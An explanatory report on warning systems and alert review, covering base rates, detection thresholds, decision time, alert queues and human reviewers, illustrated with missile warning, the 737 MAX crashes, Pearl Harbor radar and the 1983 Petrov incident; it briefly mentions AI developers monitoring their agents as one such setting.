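# Human decision time and alert filtering in automated warning systems and in AI developers' incident reporting

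## How a warning system works and the two ways it can fail

An automated warning system continuously monitors something for signs of danger and alerts people when it finds them. Armed forces use such systems to detect missile launches, airlines to warn pilots of high ground or nearby aircraft, refineries to catch a process drifting out of its limits, and hospitals to monitor patients. AI developers use them to monitor users' conversations and the actions of their own AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). In each case, a program does the searching because there is far too much material for people to look through, and a person usually decides how to respond.

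A warning system can fail by missing a real danger or by raising a false alarm. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, and making it less sensitive does the opposite. When the danger is rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones, even if the detector is excellent.

### The chain from sensor to response

The American missile warning system is a useful example because its links are separate and named. It starts with sensors, which produce measurements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US Space Force operates ground radars that track incoming missiles and infrared satellites, called the Space-Based Infrared System, that detect and track launches.

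A detector consists of a program and the rule it applies. It compares a measurement, such as a bright spot or a radar echo, with the pattern a launch would produce and issues an alert if the match is close enough. Air University's *AU Space Primer* (2003) describes how ground stations processed data from an older generation of satellites, in service from the early 1970s, and sent reports to operations centers at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and elsewhere.

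The alert then reaches a filter stage, a person or program that passes on only some of the alerts it receives. In the Cold War system described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, this was the command director of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command. The director received the launch data automatically and immediately contacted sensor sites around the world to check it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's command center opened a conference with NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America.

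The director passed on a judgment that contained much less information than the readings behind it, and the recipients could not fully reconstruct those readings. In 1985, GAO, the congressional audit office, noted that four primary command centers processed missile sensor data but only Cheyenne Mountain received it from every sensor. The other three worked from some of the sensors plus whatever Cheyenne Mountain sent them.

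Escalation means passing an alert to someone with more authority or more information. Here it ends with the president, who is the decision-maker. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes a network that runs from the warning sensors through interpretation facilities and command posts, and links the president to the nuclear forces. The last step is the response, which is whatever those forces then do, including nothing.

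In other systems, one person handles several links in the chain. When a cockpit device warns that the aircraft is too close to the ground, the pilot judges the alert, decides what to do and does it. In every system, a real danger can be missed at any link, because the sensor does not register it, the detector rates it too weak or the filter stage dismisses it. A false alarm causes a false response only if it gets through every link.

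### Hits, misses and false alarms

A danger is either real or not, and the detector either issues an alert or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is a real danger that the detector flags. A miss is a real danger that the detector doesn't flag, or that someone later dismisses. A false alarm is an alert when there is no real danger. The fourth outcome, no danger and no alert, occurs nearly all the time.

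Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, say both kinds of error occur because the evidence is usually ambiguous. Their example is glaucoma, which tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 therefore indicates disease, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye. The doctor has to choose a threshold, the strength of evidence at which a case counts as positive. With any threshold between 10 and 40, some healthy eyes will fall above it and some diseased eyes below.

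Better software does not eliminate the problem. Algorithms help decide which airline passengers get extra screening or who goes on a watch list. CREATE (2022), a research center at the University of Southern California, says that however accurate these algorithms are, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap.

Describing a detector therefore takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real dangers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither is enough on its own. For example, a detector that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Yet Swets and colleagues reported in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers accepted this.

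### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

Someone looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, rather than the hit rate. The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of monitored cases in which the danger is real.

Write p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Out of N monitored cases, p × N are real, and the detector flags h × p × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N are harmless, and the detector flags f × (1 − p) × N of those. The real share of all the alerts is then

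positive predictive value = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given a danger into the probability of a danger given an alert.

Suppose a system monitors 1,000,000 cases, of which 10 are real. Its detector catches 99% of the real cases and flags only 0.1% of the others.

| | Real danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.9 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
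| No alert | 0.1 | 998,990 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

About 10 alerts are real and about 1,000 are false, so an alert has roughly a 1% chance of being real. Raising the hit rate to 100% would only increase that chance from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make half the alerts real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

The alerts are still informative. An alert raises the chance that a given case is real from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, a nearly thousandfold increase. The chance remains low after an alert because real cases are so rare.

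When intrusions make up only a tiny share of a computer system's log records, the proportion of alerts that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates this with assumed figures for a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alerts are real. If it catches only 70% at the same false-alarm rate, 58% are real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts are real, even with perfect detection.

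The same test can be useful in one setting and nearly useless in another. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a lie detector with an accuracy index of 0.80, meaning that, given one liar and one truthful person, it ranks the liar as more deceptive 80% of the time. Suppose the examiner sets it to catch half of all liars. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying. Among employees, of whom 1 in 1,000 is a security risk, the figure is 0.4%. Raising the index to 0.90 would cut false alarms per hit only about threefold, according to an appendix from the National Academies, whereas moving from the suspects to the employees multiplies them by about 1,000.

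The extreme case is an explosives detector that the Federal Aviation Administration considered in the 1980s. It had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that in routine use it would produce 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. That implies about one bomb in every 100 million bags.

### Where to put the threshold

Whether people should act on alerts that are nearly all false depends on the consequences of the errors. Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics first developed for electronic signals, provides a rule for deciding.

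Take a case that has probability q of being real, given all the evidence. Passing it on is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of passing it on is (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing it is a mistake only if it is real, so the expected cost of dismissal is q × the cost of a miss. Passing it on is the cheaper choice when

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

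The left side is the odds that the danger is real. By Bayes' rule these odds equal the odds before the evidence came in, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Substituting gives the rule: pass a case on when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

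Swets and colleagues give a slightly fuller version, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). It counts the benefits of correct decisions as well as the losses from wrong ones, so the weight given to a miss includes the good that catching the danger would have done.

If the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio is 99,999 / 10,000, or about 10. A case that only just reaches this ratio has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real but is still worth passing on.

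The detector in the million-case example does far better, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, for an alert. At the same costs, following up every alert wastes about 1,000 units on false alarms, while ignoring them all costs about 99,000 units in misses. Even with this detector, following up every alert is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 100 times as much as a false alarm. Otherwise, the reviewer would do better to ignore the alerts.

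When the base rate changes, the threshold should change too, but people often leave it where it was. Manufacturers of early HIV tests chose their thresholds when the tests screened donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The groups tested ranged from low-risk blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000, to visitors at methadone clinics, with about 45,000 per 100,000. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if costs stay equal, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, ranges from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

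The rule's weak point is that somebody has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and competent people disagree widely about this. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centers, in which 43% would advise a patient against pregnancy once the probability of infection passed 15%, while another 30% would wait until it reached 95%. When an organization leaves the choice open, its staff make it for themselves. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, with 121 technicians using ultrasound and 133 using an electrical method. Individual technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

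The consequences of an error also differ from one stage to the next. A conference call about a false missile alert takes a few people some minutes, but launching missiles over it would be a catastrophe. The same rule therefore yields a low threshold near the sensors and a very high one near the response. The base rate changes too, because the positive predictive value of the alerts leaving one stage is the base rate for the next. How much a human reviewer then adds depends on how well that person distinguishes real alerts from false ones.

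### Trading errors and reducing them

Lowering a threshold lets in more real cases and more harmless ones, because the two overlap in the range it newly includes. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. In their example, a radiologist who acts on any mammogram with at least a 5% probability of cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. With no change in skill, lowering the cutoff to 2% means the radiologist catches 95 cancers but alarms 50 healthy women.

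Better evidence, by contrast, separates the two groups more clearly. In one experiment, general radiologists read mammograms first in their usual way, and months later with a checklist of visual features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could also have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%, or improved both by less. For 1,000 patients at a referral hospital, 320 of them with cancer, that means 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues caution that the gains may have shrunk since, because a less invasive biopsy made false alarms less harmful and probably led doctors to lower their thresholds.

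*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) shows both effects in American tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016. In 1986, forecasters issued warnings for about a quarter of tornadoes before they formed. By the early 2000s, they did so for about 70%. Part of the gain came because forecasters got better at telling which storms would produce tornadoes, starting in the early 1990s, most likely thanks to a new radar network. Another part came in the late 1990s, when forecasters lowered their threshold for issuing a warning.

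The trend reversed in 2012. False alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with advance warning, to about 50% in 2013–2016, with most of the decline among weaker tornadoes. Forecasters' ability to tell which storms would produce tornadoes stayed roughly constant. Brooks and Correia infer that the main change was a higher threshold for issuing warnings, after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011 brought calls for fewer false alarms. A shorter default duration for warnings also played a part. The inference is statistical and rests on an assumed base rate, because nobody records the storms that forecasters considered but decided not to warn about. But the pattern matches what the theory predicts when people demand fewer false alarms and the evidence stays the same. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the harm from either kind of error.

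Evidence often improves with time, as more sensors report and a track becomes clearer. But waiting leaves less time to respond, so a system may warn sooner on weaker evidence. The Nautilus Institute (2026) finds this choice in a redacted US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, where the doctrine for regional theaters accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert.

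## How much time an operator has and how much is needed

Decision time is the time left to judge an alert after subtracting the delays of detection, relay and response:

decision time = time to harm − detection delay − relay delay − response time

Time to harm runs from the start of the danger, such as a missile launch, until the damage occurs. The detection delay ends when the detector issues an alert, and the relay delay ends when that alert reaches the person who decides. Response time is how long the chosen action takes to work after the decision. It must also fit within the time to harm, because a correct decision is useless if too little time remains to carry it out.

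If the result is negative, nobody can respond in time, however quickly they decide, and the designers need earlier detection, a faster response or an automatic one.

### A missile, an aircraft and a storage tank

The figures in these three examples are round assumptions, chosen to show how the subtraction works.

Suppose a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine near the coast takes 12. In both cases, the satellites and ground stations need 2 minutes to issue an alert. Checking the alert, setting up the conference call and briefing the president take another 8 minutes. Sending a launch order and getting the country's own missiles out of their silos take 8 more.

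| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 30 | 12 |
| Detection delay | 2 | 2 |
| Relay delay | 8 | 8 |
| Response time | 8 | 8 |
| Decision time | 12 | −6 |

The submarine's missile takes 40% as long to arrive, but the delays are as long as before, so the president has no time left to decide. To leave the president even 3 minutes, the armed forces would have to cut the delays from 18 minutes to 9. That would be hard, because much of the relay delay is spent on useful work, such as the NORAD director's calls to other sensor sites.

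The deadline also depends on the response. In this example, the president wants to launch missiles before incoming ones destroy them. A president confident that enough weapons would survive an attack, for instance aboard submarines, could wait until after impact and learn for certain whether the alert was real. Some proposals to lengthen missile decision time rely on this.

Pilots have far less time. Airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Suppose the instruction to climb comes 25 seconds before two aircraft would meet, and the designers expect the pilot to start climbing within about 5 seconds. The other 20 seconds are response time, which the aircraft needs to gain height. At 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, it climbs about 500 feet in that time. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to start, the aircraft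 climbs only 250 feet.

Within those 5 seconds the pilot has to notice the instruction, understand it and move the controls, which leaves no time to look for the other aircraft or check whether the device is right. If a controller gives a contradictory order, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, the pilot must already know which to obey. In practice, the people who design the system and train the pilots make most of the decision years in advance.

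Operators at a process plant often have more time, and its engineers can choose how much by setting the level at which an alarm sounds. Suppose a storage tank overflows at 10 meters, the level is rising by 5 centimeters a minute, and the alarm sounds at 8.5 meters, 30 minutes before the overflow. If the instrument lags by 1 minute, the operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, and a colleague needs 12 minutes to walk to a valve and close it, the operator has 16 minutes to work out what is wrong. An alarm at 9.5 meters would sound only 10 minutes before the overflow, which is 4 minutes too late to prevent it even if the operator needed no time to decide.

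Setting the alarm at 7 meters would add half an hour, but if the level often reaches 7 meters in normal operation, most of the alarms will be false. An early alarm therefore has the same trade-off as a low threshold. Decision time also depends on how fast the tank fills. If the level rises twice as fast, an alarm at 8.5 meters leaves the operator 1 minute to decide instead of 16.

### How long people take to diagnose a problem

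Whether 16 minutes is enough depends on how long the operator needs, which varies by person and by fault. The probability that an operator will need longer than the time available is more useful than the average time needed, because even if operators take 10 minutes on average, some will take more than 16.

Analysts of nuclear power plants need to estimate this probability. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they combine the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other equipment to estimate how likely the reactor core is to be damaged. Operators can often prevent the damage if they understand the problem in time, so the analysts treat operators as another component that may fail.

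The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Sandia, a government laboratory, to produce a handbook on human error, known by its report number, NUREG/CR-1278. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) was a draft for interim use and comment. The final *Handbook of human-reliability analysis* provides methods and estimated error probabilities for people assessing plants, and is also meant to help them find equipment and procedures that make mistakes more likely.

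The handbook has one generic time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that the control room crew has still not made a correct diagnosis at each time after the first clear sign of trouble. An analyst works out the decision time and reads the failure probability off the curve. The handbook also has rules for adjusting the curve to the conditions at a particular plant, such as features of the task that help or hinder the crew.

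A made-up example shows how much depends on the shape of the curve. Diagnosis times tend to be lopsided, with many crews finishing quickly and a few taking very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, often fits such data. If m is the median time and σ measures the spread, then

probability of no diagnosis by time t = 1 − Φ(ln(t / m) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. Take two groups of crews that both have a median of 5 minutes but differ slightly in spread. The figures below follow from the formula and are not the handbook's.

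| Minutes since the first clear sign | Not yet diagnosed, σ = 0.8 | Not yet diagnosed, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 19% | 24% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.65% |

The two groups look much alike at 10 minutes, but at 60 minutes one is nearly seven times as likely as the other to have failed. Testing 30 crews would not reveal this difference, because in either group all 30 would most likely finish within the hour. Risk assessments depend on these small probabilities because nuclear accidents often leave operators a good deal of time. So few very slow crews have been observed that someone has to estimate the far end of the curve by judgment or by assuming a formula like this one.

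The handbook's curve came mainly from expert opinion. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) made this criticism from inside Sandia in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, and thanked Swain for his help. They found that all the rival methods they surveyed also relied greatly on judgment, because data on operators' actual performance were very sparse. One method used a different single curve, also drawn from expert opinion. Two others had three curves each, and the analyst chose among them by judging whether an action required practiced skill, applying a rule or reasoning from knowledge.

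Weston and colleagues first tried to improve on this by using judgment more systematically. They planned to rate how hard each emergency was to recognize and how hard it was to decide what to do. Emergencies with the same two ratings would share a curve, based on times measured in a simulator. To test the idea, they collected difficulty ratings from instructors and operators, and timed crews during training exercises on the simulator for LaSalle, a nuclear plant in Illinois.

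The ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to how long the crews took. Weston and colleagues thought this cast doubt on every method that relies mainly on judgment. It is certainly a problem for those methods, because the raters knew the plant and the emergencies. But they were rating difficulty, and the handbook's curve is an estimate of time. The result therefore gives a reason to distrust expert opinion about diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the handbook's probabilities are too high or too low.

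For their second attempt, Weston and colleagues timed crews in the simulator responding to the accidents that a preliminary risk assessment had identified as the most important for LaSalle. They grouped actions that were similar in practice, such as starting a system by hand before it would start automatically. If statistical tests supported a group, they pooled its times and fitted a lognormal curve to them, which gave ten curves instead of one.

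The new curves are based on observed behavior, but they still have the difficulty with rare, very slow crews, because probabilities beyond the longest observed time come from the fitted formula. The crews also came from one plant and were in drills, where people expect something to go wrong. An operator on a quiet night shift may take longer to believe the instruments.

Weston and colleagues separated diagnosis, which includes deciding what to do, from the physical action that follows. This matches the distinction between decision time and response time. If the probability of failing to diagnose the problem in time is d, and the probability of then failing to carry out the action is a, the crew fails overall with probability

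d + (1 − d) × a

With d at 4% and a at 1%, this comes to about 5%. The analyst then multiplies it by the probability of the equipment failures that caused the emergency. If those have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, the chance that they happen and the crew fails to recover is about 1 in 200,000. If d is really 40%, that chance rises to about 1 in 25,000. An error in the time curve therefore changes the estimated risk of an accident almost in proportion. For the action itself, Weston and colleagues accepted the handbook's existing estimates.

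### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested a much simpler assumption about human response. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because an American company had designed the aircraft, and it published its findings on the design process in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

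Both crashes involved software called MCAS. If either of the aircraft's two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again 5 seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches, as part of a procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

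When Boeing assessed what would happen if the software activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow procedures memorized in training, and that "the pilot will take immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing gave no figure in seconds for "immediate" and in effect treated the time pilots needed as practically zero.

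On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the requirements were for equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots would respond led to weaker protection in case they were slow.

Boeing checked pilots' responses in a flight simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as the software would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that such a sensor would produce.

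In the real flights, those warnings came first. On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, one sensor gave a reading far higher than the other. At about the time of takeoff, this set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The crews also received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The software began pushing the nose down only after the pilots had retracted the flaps.

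The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight countered several of these movements before the captain used the cutout switches. When he switched the system back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he cut it out again. The crew worked through three checklists, flew on and landed safely. The next day, the crew of the flight that crashed countered the software's movements more than 20 times in about 6 minutes but did not fully counter the last few.

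The Ethiopian captain started to counter the first movement about 3 seconds after it ended, and the crew appear to have used the cutout switches soon afterward. But the nose still tended to drop, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. The software pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft began to dive.

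By one measure, both accident crews reacted fast, since they countered the first movement. But they did not immediately identify a runaway stabilizer and start the procedure for it. Timing only their first reaction would have counted as a success a response that still lacked a diagnosis. The term "immediate action" does not clearly distinguish responding to a symptom from understanding its cause.

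The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider all possible alerts whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, and to develop ways of testing such assumptions. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

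The NTSB based these findings on preliminary accident reports, before the final ones came out. It stressed that it had not analyzed the pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities, so the findings do not establish how much of either crash was due to design, training or the crews. They do show that Boeing's simulator tests measured responses to a much clearer situation than the one the pilots faced. Weston and colleagues had the advantage of running whole accident scenarios in their second round of drills.

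### How a queue uses up decision time

The alerts discussed so far each reached someone who could start on them at once. In many organizations, alerts first wait in a queue, and that wait is part of the relay delay. The same may happen at an AI developer whose staff review alerts about its agents.

Alerts can wait a long time even when the reviewer can handle more than arrive. Suppose a reviewer takes 10 minutes per alert on average, or 6 an hour, and 5 arrive each hour. If the alerts arrive at random and the review times also vary at random, an alert waits 50 minutes on average before its review starts, and an hour passes on average between its arrival and the end of the review. If 5.5 arrive each hour, that hour becomes two.

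A reviewer cannot save up idle time. If no alerts arrive for half an hour and then six arrive together, the idle 30 minutes don't give the reviewer any more time to handle them.

The calculation uses the simplest standard model of a queue. Alerts arrive independently at an average rate λ, and one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate μ. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. W is the average time from an alert's arrival to the completion of its review, and L is the average number of alerts waiting or under review.

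A new alert finds L others ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ to finish, and so does the new alert itself, so W = (L + 1) / μ. In a steady state, L also equals λ × W, because λ alerts arrive per hour and each stays for W hours. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The average time depends on the gap between the arrival rate and the review rate. If 5 alerts arrive an hour and the operator can review 6, the gap is 1 alert an hour and the average time is one hour. An extra half an alert an hour increases the workload by only 10%, but it halves the gap and so doubles the average time.

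In this model the total time is exponentially distributed, so the probability that an alert takes longer than t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The last column below applies this to alerts that need an answer within 30 minutes.

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to completion | Share taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 37% |
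| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 78% |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 95% |

To answer alerts promptly, a reviewer must often be idle. To keep the share of late answers to 10%, this reviewer could accept only about 1.4 alerts an hour and would be idle more than three-quarters of the time. A manager who regards that idle time as waste and fills it with more alerts will use up the time available for decisions.

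The queue also affects where to set a detector's threshold. Suppose a more sensitive setting raises the hit rate from 90% to 95%, halving the share of dangers the detector misses, but also raises the number of alerts from 5 an hour to 5.5. The extra alerts are mostly false, and the real ones have to wait behind them. If each real alert needs an answer within 30 minutes, the reviewer finishes 39% of them in time at the old setting and only 22% at the new one. Even if every review is correct, the share of real dangers caught in time falls from about 35% to 21%.

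Reviewing the most urgent alerts first would help, provided that a person or program can identify them beforehand. If the sorting is wrong, a real alert can wait longer than it would have in a first-come, first-served queue.

### Why averages mislead when alerts come in bursts

The model allows for some chance clustering but assumes that one alert does not make another more likely. When that assumption fails, the average number of alerts per hour is of very little use for estimating the delay.

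A reviewer who needs exactly 10 minutes per alert and receives 40 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 400 minutes of work, whenever the alerts arrive. If they arrive evenly, one every 12 minutes, each is finished 10 minutes after it arrives. If all 40 arrive together near the end of the shift, the last is finished 6 hours and 40 minutes after it arrives, and the average delay is 3 hours and 25 minutes.

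Averages taken over time are misleading in another way. In the second shift, all 40 alerts arrived when the reviewer had many others to handle, yet a manager who checked at a random moment would probably find the reviewer idle and conclude that the team had plenty of capacity. To see what happens to a typical alert, the manager has to average over alerts instead of hours, and preferably look at the slowest ones as well.

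Real emergencies tend to produce bursts of alerts because one fault can trigger many detectors. The NTSB explains that in closely connected aircraft systems, each system that registers a failure can issue its own alert. In the 737 MAX, a single bad sensor reading triggered the stick shaker, the disagreement alerts and the software's nose-down commands. The crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, also received a succession of failure messages. French investigators found that these messages did not help the crew work out quickly that ice or another obstruction had blocked the airspeed probes.

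A burst like this differs from 40 unrelated alerts because one correct diagnosis may explain all of them. Unless the operator can see that the alerts belong together, they may work through the symptoms one at a time while the cause remains. For this reason, the NTSB wanted cockpit systems to show pilots which action takes priority when several alerts appear together.

People may also work more slowly during a burst. According to research that NTSB cites, competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources and narrow attention, so that responses come late or in the wrong order. The simple queue model leaves this out because it uses the same average speed for the reviewer at all times. Even a small slowdown matters when there is little spare capacity. If 5 alerts arrive each hour and the reviewer slows from 6 an hour to 5.5, the average time to clear an alert, including its wait in the queue,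 rises from one hour to two. The increase would be the same if the reviewer kept working at 6 an hour but arrivals rose to 5.5.

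## One person between the alarm and the response

A reviewer who has enough time can still dismiss a real alert or pass on a false one.

In the earlier million-case example, with the numbers rounded, the detector catches all 10 real dangers and issues 1,000 false alerts. Suppose a reviewer passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
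| Alerts reaching the reviewer | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Alerts passed on | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Alerts dismissed | 1 | 950 | 0.1% |

The next person in the chain receives 59 alerts instead of 1,010, and about one in seven is real instead of one in a hundred. But one in ten real dangers now gets no response.

A reviewer passes on a share r of real alerts and a share s of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passed-on alert is real are the original odds multiplied by the reviewer's likelihood ratio, r / s. Here r / s is 18, which turns odds of 10 to 1,000 into odds of 9 to 50. A reviewer who passes on half of each kind has a ratio of 1. The share of alerts that are real stays at 1%, and half the real alerts are lost, as if alerts were deleted at random.

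This reviewer prevents 950 false responses and adds one miss, so the reviewer is worth having if one miss is less bad than 950 false responses.

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer's value. This reviewer judges 959 of the 1,010 alerts correctly, or 95%. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every real one.

A reviewer also cannot recover dangers that the detector missed, because the reviewer sees only flagged cases. If the detector flags 7 of 10 real dangers, even a perfect reviewer leaves 3 undetected, and the reviewer in the example forwards an average of 6.3. Finding the missed dangers requires lowering the detector's threshold, adding another detector or searching the unflagged cases. A good reviewer can make a lower threshold practical, as long as there is enough time to review the extra alerts.

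The arithmetic treats r and s as fixed, but in practice both depend on what the reviewer can see, what they know, their instructions and how long they have to decide. All four differed across the three cases below.

### The radar contact at Opana Point

Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, on the morning of December 7, 1941. An Army radar crew at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu, had picked them up nearly 50 minutes earlier. The radar had no automatic detector, so a soldier watched a screen and decided what each echo meant. The case therefore shows human review without automation.

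Private Joseph Lockard was at the screen. His shift ended at 7:00, but the truck taking him to breakfast had not come, so he left the set on. According to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, at 7:02 he saw an echo 136 miles away, so large that he suspected an equipment fault. He checked, found none and decided it was a flight of aircraft. His colleague, Private George Elliott, then phoned the information center at Fort Shafter.

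The switchboard operator there thought everyone had left, but he found an officer and relayed his answer that it was all right. Lockard asked to speak to the officer directly. He gave the direction, distance and apparent size of the flight, and said it looked like an unusually large number of planes. The officer was unmoved. Lockard was a private arguing with a lieutenant, and he testified that he and Elliott had gone "as far as we thought was reasonably safe".

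The officer was Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. According to the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, he had worked one earlier shift at the center, the previous Wednesday, and had seen its plotting board in operation only once. "I did not know what my duties were," he said. The soldiers who marked aircraft positions on the board had gone to breakfast, and no controller was on duty. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* quotes Tyler as later explaining that the center did not yet have staff to identify aircraft.

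Tyler thought the planes were probably American. On his way to work before dawn, he had heard a radio station playing, which he took as a sign that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. The Navy kept its movements secret, so the planes could also have come from its ships. He told the radar crew not to worry and did not call anyone.

Even by his own timing, Tyler had about half an hour to telephone someone. He put the call at about 7:20, and the National Park Service puts Elliott's first contact at 7:06 and the first attack, on an Army airfield, at 7:50.

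His guess was reasonable for most echoes. On other mornings, Lockard had tracked patrols, a regular passenger flying boat and planes on practice flights. But Lockard had told Tyler that this echo was exceptional, and calling a controller would have taken a few minutes. By the cost rule described earlier, even a small chance of an attack justified the call, but nobody had given Tyler that rule or any other. He told the Roberts Commission that no forces were standing ready that morning, so it isn't clear how much a call would have achieved.

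### The Soviet satellite warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow. His center's job was to check launch warnings from a new network of Soviet satellites and forward the valid ones (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

A siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". The protocol required him to decide based on the computer's readings. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the country's leaders with less time. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) puts the time he had at 10 minutes.

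Petrov knew his system far better than Tyler knew his. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs, according to Russia Matters, and the military had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He had several reasons to doubt the alert. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, but the system had reported only five missiles. Specialists watching the American missile forces by other means had seen nothing. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 internal checks, which struck him as too good to be true.

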